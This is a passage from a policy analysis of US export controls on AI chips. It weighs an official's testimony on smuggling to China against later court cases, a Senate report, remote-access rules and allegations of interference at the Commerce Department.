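Members of Congress took up a similar idea in May 2025 with the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. It is not yet law, but in mid-November 2026 senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress almost always passes the defence bill, and negotiators were expected to release the final text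 in December.

The requirement's effect would depend heavily on how the Commerce Department used it. Under the draft, companies could meet it through inspections, their own statements or location signals. A company's statement offers little assurance, since the shell company in Kuala Lumpur also signed a promise not to re-export.

Inspections are better, but they have a weakness. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) notes that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones, so an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but this objection doesn't depend on it. She also criticises the deadlines, since Commerce would have up to a year after the act became law to impose the requirement, and then only "to the maximum extent practicable".

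Location signals would be the strictest option. In one method, a computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. A server in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not reply to a computer in Singapore that quickly. A smuggler could disconnect the server, but the missing replies would themselves be a red flag.

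The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, questioned in March 2026 whether such tracking is possible, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the remark. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is not neutral, but it is more specific than the association's doubts.

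### Staff, computers and end-use checks

Kurland asked for money for more analysts to find violations, more export control officers abroad to inspect goods, more agents to build cases with prosecutors, and better computer systems. Romney had said he disliked giving agencies new duties and then having to find the money for them. Kurland argued that the spending would work because extra staff paid for by emergency Ukraine funding had found more violations.

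Kurland gave a dollar figure only for an AI pilot project. He told Senator Jacky Rosen that AI could combine classified, public and government data to give analysts leads to investigate, but that the Commerce Department lacked the resources to use it that way. BIS was paying for the pilot from outside its regular budget and had asked for $3 million, about the price of ten AI servers, to continue it in fiscal year 2025. BIS also wanted permanent funding for its officer in Taiwan, whose post depended on one year of Ukraine funding.

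Kurland thought his agency needed more money, as agency officials often do, but a Senate inquiry agreed in December 2024 that BIS had too little for its overseas checks and computers. He did not say how many more people he needed or how many more chips they might stop.

His best evidence was the end-use checks. BIS did at least 1,500 in 2023, about 25 for each country it visited. As a result, it put 63 parties on the Unverified List, including 31 in China that it listed because it could not get a check scheduled in time. The other 32 amount to about two for every hundred checks. This low rate could mean that most buyers are honest, or that checks often fail to expose those who are not.

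Pressure on governments can matter as much as staff. Beijing had blocked checks for more than two years, until BIS said it would put a company on the Unverified List if its government did not allow a check within 60 days. Kurland told Senator Hassan that China had since cleared the backlog and that BIS was having no trouble conducting checks anywhere in the world. BIS had completed 130 checks in China by April 2024, an improvement but still a small share of the worldwide total.

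For smuggled AI chips, however, a check inside China usually comes too late. BIS needs an address to visit, and a diverted server's paperwork lists one in the country where the server was supposed to stay. More officers would therefore help most in the transshipment countries. In April 2024 BIS had one officer in Singapore and none in Malaysia.

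## How his account compares with court cases, inquiries and later rules

The most detailed evidence on how AI chips reach China comes from criminal cases that prosecutors announced after Kurland testified. The guilty pleas and sworn affidavits describe particular shipments, so they are good evidence of the methods used. But they cover only people who were caught, and BIS agents catch people most easily inside the United States, so they are a poor guide to how common each method is.

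### Operation Gatekeeper

On October 10, 2025, Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in a case investigators called Operation Gatekeeper. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million from China to help fund the scheme.

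The Wire China reconstructed the purchases from court documents. Hsu bought from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. His first order was a $10.8 million purchase of 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November 2024 a courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

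For the second order, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global sent Hsu $1.5 million in January 2025. Two days later he paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards worth $55.6 million. This time he said the user was an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents detained the first shipment of this order in Atlanta in February.

Prosecutors say the network then switched to warehouses around New York. In *Criminal Complaint*, an affidavit, BIS special agent Fox (2025) writes that on May 12, 2025, an undercover agent saw workers in one warehouse covering Nvidia's labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", apparently a made-up brand. Filings for earlier shipments had described the goods as adapters that needed no licence and were going to Canada. They named a Colorado company as the exporter, but its address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it.

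BIS quietly removed the goods, and the smugglers concluded that the undercover agent had stolen them. They allegedly offered him $1 million to return the goods, sent six people to check the stock against an inventory, and wired the money to a bank account the government had set up. When three trucks came for the goods the next morning, BIS agents intervened. The equipment was worth about $30.3 million.

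Hsu's plea establishes that he took part in smuggling the chips, but not how many reached China, because the $160 million includes failed attempts. The account of the relabelling and the ransom comes mainly from the complaints against two other men. Fanyue Gong allegedly directed the relabelling, and Benlin Yuan allegedly organised the inspectors. Both have pleaded not guilty.

Their trial was due to start on June 15, 2026, but the judge, Kenneth Hoyt, postponed it without setting a new date. Hours after the Justice Department announced the charges in December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to vetted Chinese customers. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that one defendant's lawyers wanted White House records about this decision because they said the records might prove him innocent. Hoyt ordered prosecutors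 to produce such records, then withdrew the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Prosecutors argue that the exports were still unlicensed in 2025. That seems right, but a jury may find it harder to see the harm in smuggling a chip that the president later agreed to sell. Hsu's sentencing was set for February 18, 2026.

The case supports Kurland's account of two of the routes he named, shell companies and transshipment. It also supports his request for more agents, since the detentions in Atlanta and New Jersey required people on site.

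Kurland had stressed how hard it is to control chips that are made abroad and may never enter the United States, but Hsu's chips were already in North Carolina. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, "but here it's going directly through the U.S." He wondered how many similar schemes there were.

The case also shows a limit to asking sellers to identify the final user, because Lenovo did ask and Hsu lied. The court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the scheme, and the company said it had cooperated fully with the authorities. But Erich Grunewald, who researches chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, questioned whether it should have checked more carefully. A little-known Houston company's order of $55.6 million of AI hardware for a customer in Thailand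 surely warranted a phone call to that customer.

### The Super Micro case and help from inside

A much larger case concerns Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. The defendants allegedly hid the Chinese customers by selling through a company in Southeast Asia (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

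One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial has moved from November to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Sun's plea makes it much more likely that there was a conspiracy, but it does not prove that Liaw was part of it.

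If the charges are true, the Southeast Asian company fits Kurland's account well, but the help from inside a US server maker does not. Kurland discussed companies that knowingly break the rules, but his main example, Seagate, had sold to Huawei under its own name. He did not discuss insiders who help smugglers deceive the authorities, and his "first line of defense" works badly when companies have such insiders.

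The alleged methods are also a problem for inspections. Patel describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows Sun and another conspirator using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers, which they then put on dummy servers. An inspector who only counted the servers and recorded their serial numbers could have been fooled. To be sure, the inspector would have to switch the machines on, or at least open some of them.

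People disagree about how much of this Nvidia should have caught. In a letter to the Commerce Department, posted on the Senate Banking Committee website, senators argued that Nvidia's duty to check its customers "cannot be waived or outsourced". Grunewald was more forgiving when discussing Lenovo. He said a careless server builder could defeat even perfect checks by Nvidia, and Nvidia would not really be to blame. Grunewald's view seems fairer when a server builder hides the customer, but the senators have a point if Nvidia ignored warnings from elsewhere.

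Two smaller cases have similar features. FOX 13's *Weeks after Tampa indictments over AI chip smuggling, Trump authorizes exports* describes an alleged front company in Florida that sent Nvidia chips through other countries. On October 1, 2026, federal agents in California arrested Greg Lui, a technology company owner, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), he used false paperwork and third countries. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government. If proven, this would support Kurland's concern about state buyers much better than the four Entity List additions did.

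### How many chips get through

Senator Romney asked Kurland whether the controls were a sieve, and Kurland gave no number. In a 2025 paper for CNAS, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Nobody can count hidden shipments, so Grunewald and Fist relied on press reports and other public evidence, which is the estimate's main weakness. Traders may exaggerate to reporters, and careful smugglers never appear in the press. The result depends heavily on Grunewald and Fist's judgement about how much the public evidence misses. The top of their range is more than ten times the bottom, so quoting only the 140,000 figure gives a false impression of precision.

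The criminal cases provide a rough check on the CNAS range. Operation Gatekeeper involved around 7,000 chips, including those that BIS stopped. The Super Micro indictment gives only a dollar figure, $2.5 billion, which would buy about 67,000 chips at $300,000 per eight-chip server. The real number is probably lower, because the indictment includes the more expensive B200, and some of the servers probably moved after 2024. Still, if prosecutors can prove most of what they allege, the bottom of the CNAS range looks too low, because one group would have accounted for several times that many chips, though perhaps over two years.

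Even so, the CNAS median estimate of smuggled chips is less than a sixth of the nearly 900,000 H200-class chips that China could buy under the January 2026 licensing policy. A licensing decision can therefore affect China's supply of chips more than several years of enforcement.

Heim thought schemes like Gatekeeper were unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that developers need for the most advanced models. But he said the chips could go to research institutions or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters. That fits Kurland's emphasis on the military, although Heim did not identify a military buyer.

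Nvidia told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", and that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products. This is a reasonable argument against very large smuggled data centres, but a weaker one against a few hundred servers, which a competent buyer could probably keep running with spare parts. The Wire China also cited a Reuters report in which an unnamed senior Trump administration official said the Chinese AI company DeepSeek may have trained a model on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips.

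Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had earlier said that buyers understand diversion is not allowed and "monitor themselves very carefully", according to Stephen Nellis of Reuters. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Huang's remarks were "not simply wrong in hindsight", because press reports had contradicted them at the time. Huang and Kurland both relied on customers to police themselves, but Kurland said industry needed to do more, while Huang was saying that Nvidia's customers already did enough.

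### The Senate report on BIS

In December 2024 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, chaired by Senator Blumenthal, published a staff report on how BIS had enforced the semiconductor controls on Russia. It found that BIS's budget, about $191 million, had barely changed since 2010 when adjusted for inflation, and that BIS had too few people for its overseas checks and relied on outdated computer systems. These findings strongly support the request Kurland had made to Congress in April.

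The report was much more critical of how BIS dealt with companies. It concluded that the agency relied too heavily on voluntary compliance by chipmakers, and it recommended larger fines and regular outside reviews of the chipmakers' export control plans. That conclusion counts against the approach of letters, lists and requests that Kurland described. Blumenthal had already challenged that approach, telling Kurland that talk was cheap.

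Kurland could reply that he had no power to write new duties for companies. That is a fair defence, but it suggests that money alone would not have fixed the problem. Outside reviews should work better for AI servers than for the Russia-bound chips covered in the report, because the servers are easier to trace.

Kurland's approach also depends on BIS talking to companies. Powers (2026) writes in *Mind the Gap*, a piece for CSIS, that the Commerce Department now emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. If that continues, companies will have to find more of the red flags themselves.

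### Renting chips abroad

Every hardware route that Kurland described delivers chips to someone who is not allowed to have them. A Chinese company can get much of the same benefit by using chips remotely. It can send its data and software to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and receive the results over the internet.

Export rules mostly control the movement of goods. BIS can require a licence to send a chip out of the United States, from one foreign country to another, or to someone else within the same country. But if a Malaysian company lawfully imported a server and rented it remotely to a customer in Shenzhen, the server stayed in Malaysia and there was usually no shipment to license. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS warned about certain dangerous uses, such as training models for weapons of mass destruction, but ordinary commercial rental was largely outside the controls.

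This complicates Kurland's claim that the "biggest vulnerability" was goods that should go through the licensing system but do not. Remote access, which his testimony left out, did not require anyone to avoid that system.

Chinese companies can also set up subsidiaries abroad and buy chips for them. On May 31, 2026, BIS clarified that anyone selling advanced AI chips to a subsidiary whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China needs a licence, wherever the subsidiary is. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), a gap in enforcement may previously have let these subsidiaries buy Blackwell chips without licences. Trump administration officials disputed that the gap had ever existed. The clarification did not address renting chips.

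The November 2026 rule deals directly with renting. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to supply chips if it knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The bureau will decide on applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

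Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. The 64 servers in the earlier example would fall below it.

BIS counts chips in separate data centres together if the centres are linked to work as one, but a Chinese company might still rent fewer chips at each of several unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but much better for running a finished model, because each site can answer different users' requests.

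The parts of the rule take effect at different times:

- The licence requirements for new shipments began on November 19, 2026, both for data centres above the threshold and for the five countries BIS considers risky. Some shipments already on their way had 30 days' grace.
- The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may revise the rule afterwards.
- Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, which means until February 17, 2027. Those that continue without one risk future export restrictions.

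The requirement for the five countries, which include Malaysia and Singapore, applies more directly to the smuggling Kurland described. In the earlier example, the servers could go to Malaysia without a licence because the buyer appeared to have no Chinese parent. BIS would now review the buyer before the servers left. But the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, if the seller reports the transaction. Hsu easily invented an American user for Lenovo, and another smuggler could try the same lie for a Malaysian order.

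The new licences will also add work at BIS, which has been losing staff. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported that the agency had turnover of nearly 20 percent and processed about 25 percent fewer licences.

### Alleged interference at Commerce

Kurland argued that extra staff find more violations, and one agent's career gives his argument some support. Tyler Fox joined BIS from the Drug Enforcement Administration in July 2024. Sixteen months later, he swore the complaint setting out the evidence against Yuan in one of the agency's biggest chip cases.

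The Commerce Department has since sought to more than double the staff Kurland had in 2024. Its budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 included 290 enforcement agents and 23 support specialists, at a cost of nearly $152 million, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Lutnick told Congress in April 2026 that the agents were "massively economically and intellectually important".

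In November and December 2026, however, news reports alleged that Lutnick and others had held back the investigators they already had. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), reported that Commerce investigators had spent months examining a Singaporean company they suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips to China when their work suddenly stopped. A week later, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reported that former officials claimed the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling.

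The broadest allegation came on December 3 in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, according to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). One former official said, "Cases died inside Commerce." Investigators grew so frustrated that they began taking cases to the FBI.

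These allegations are serious, but former officials may have grievances, and a supervisor can have good reasons to stop a weak case. Lutnick had earlier said publicly that he wanted more enforcement. He was due to testify about Nvidia on December 17. Kurland has made no known public comment on the allegations, and there is no sign that he was involved in the events. He had moved to the licensing and policy side of BIS by March 2025.

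If the allegations are true, Kurland's argument for more resources is incomplete. An extra agent can find another suspicious shipment, but that achieves little if the agent's superiors stop the case. The same money might do more at the FBI, or at BIS with some protection against political interference. Kurland's evidence came from extra staff, paid for by emergency Ukraine funding, who were working on a problem their leaders wanted to solve.

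Some enforcement continued in 2025. BIS agents made the Gatekeeper detentions in February and May, and Fox filed his complaint in November. The announcement of Lui's arrest in October 2026 credited an FBI investigation and quoted the head of enforcement at BIS, but it did not say which agency opened the case.
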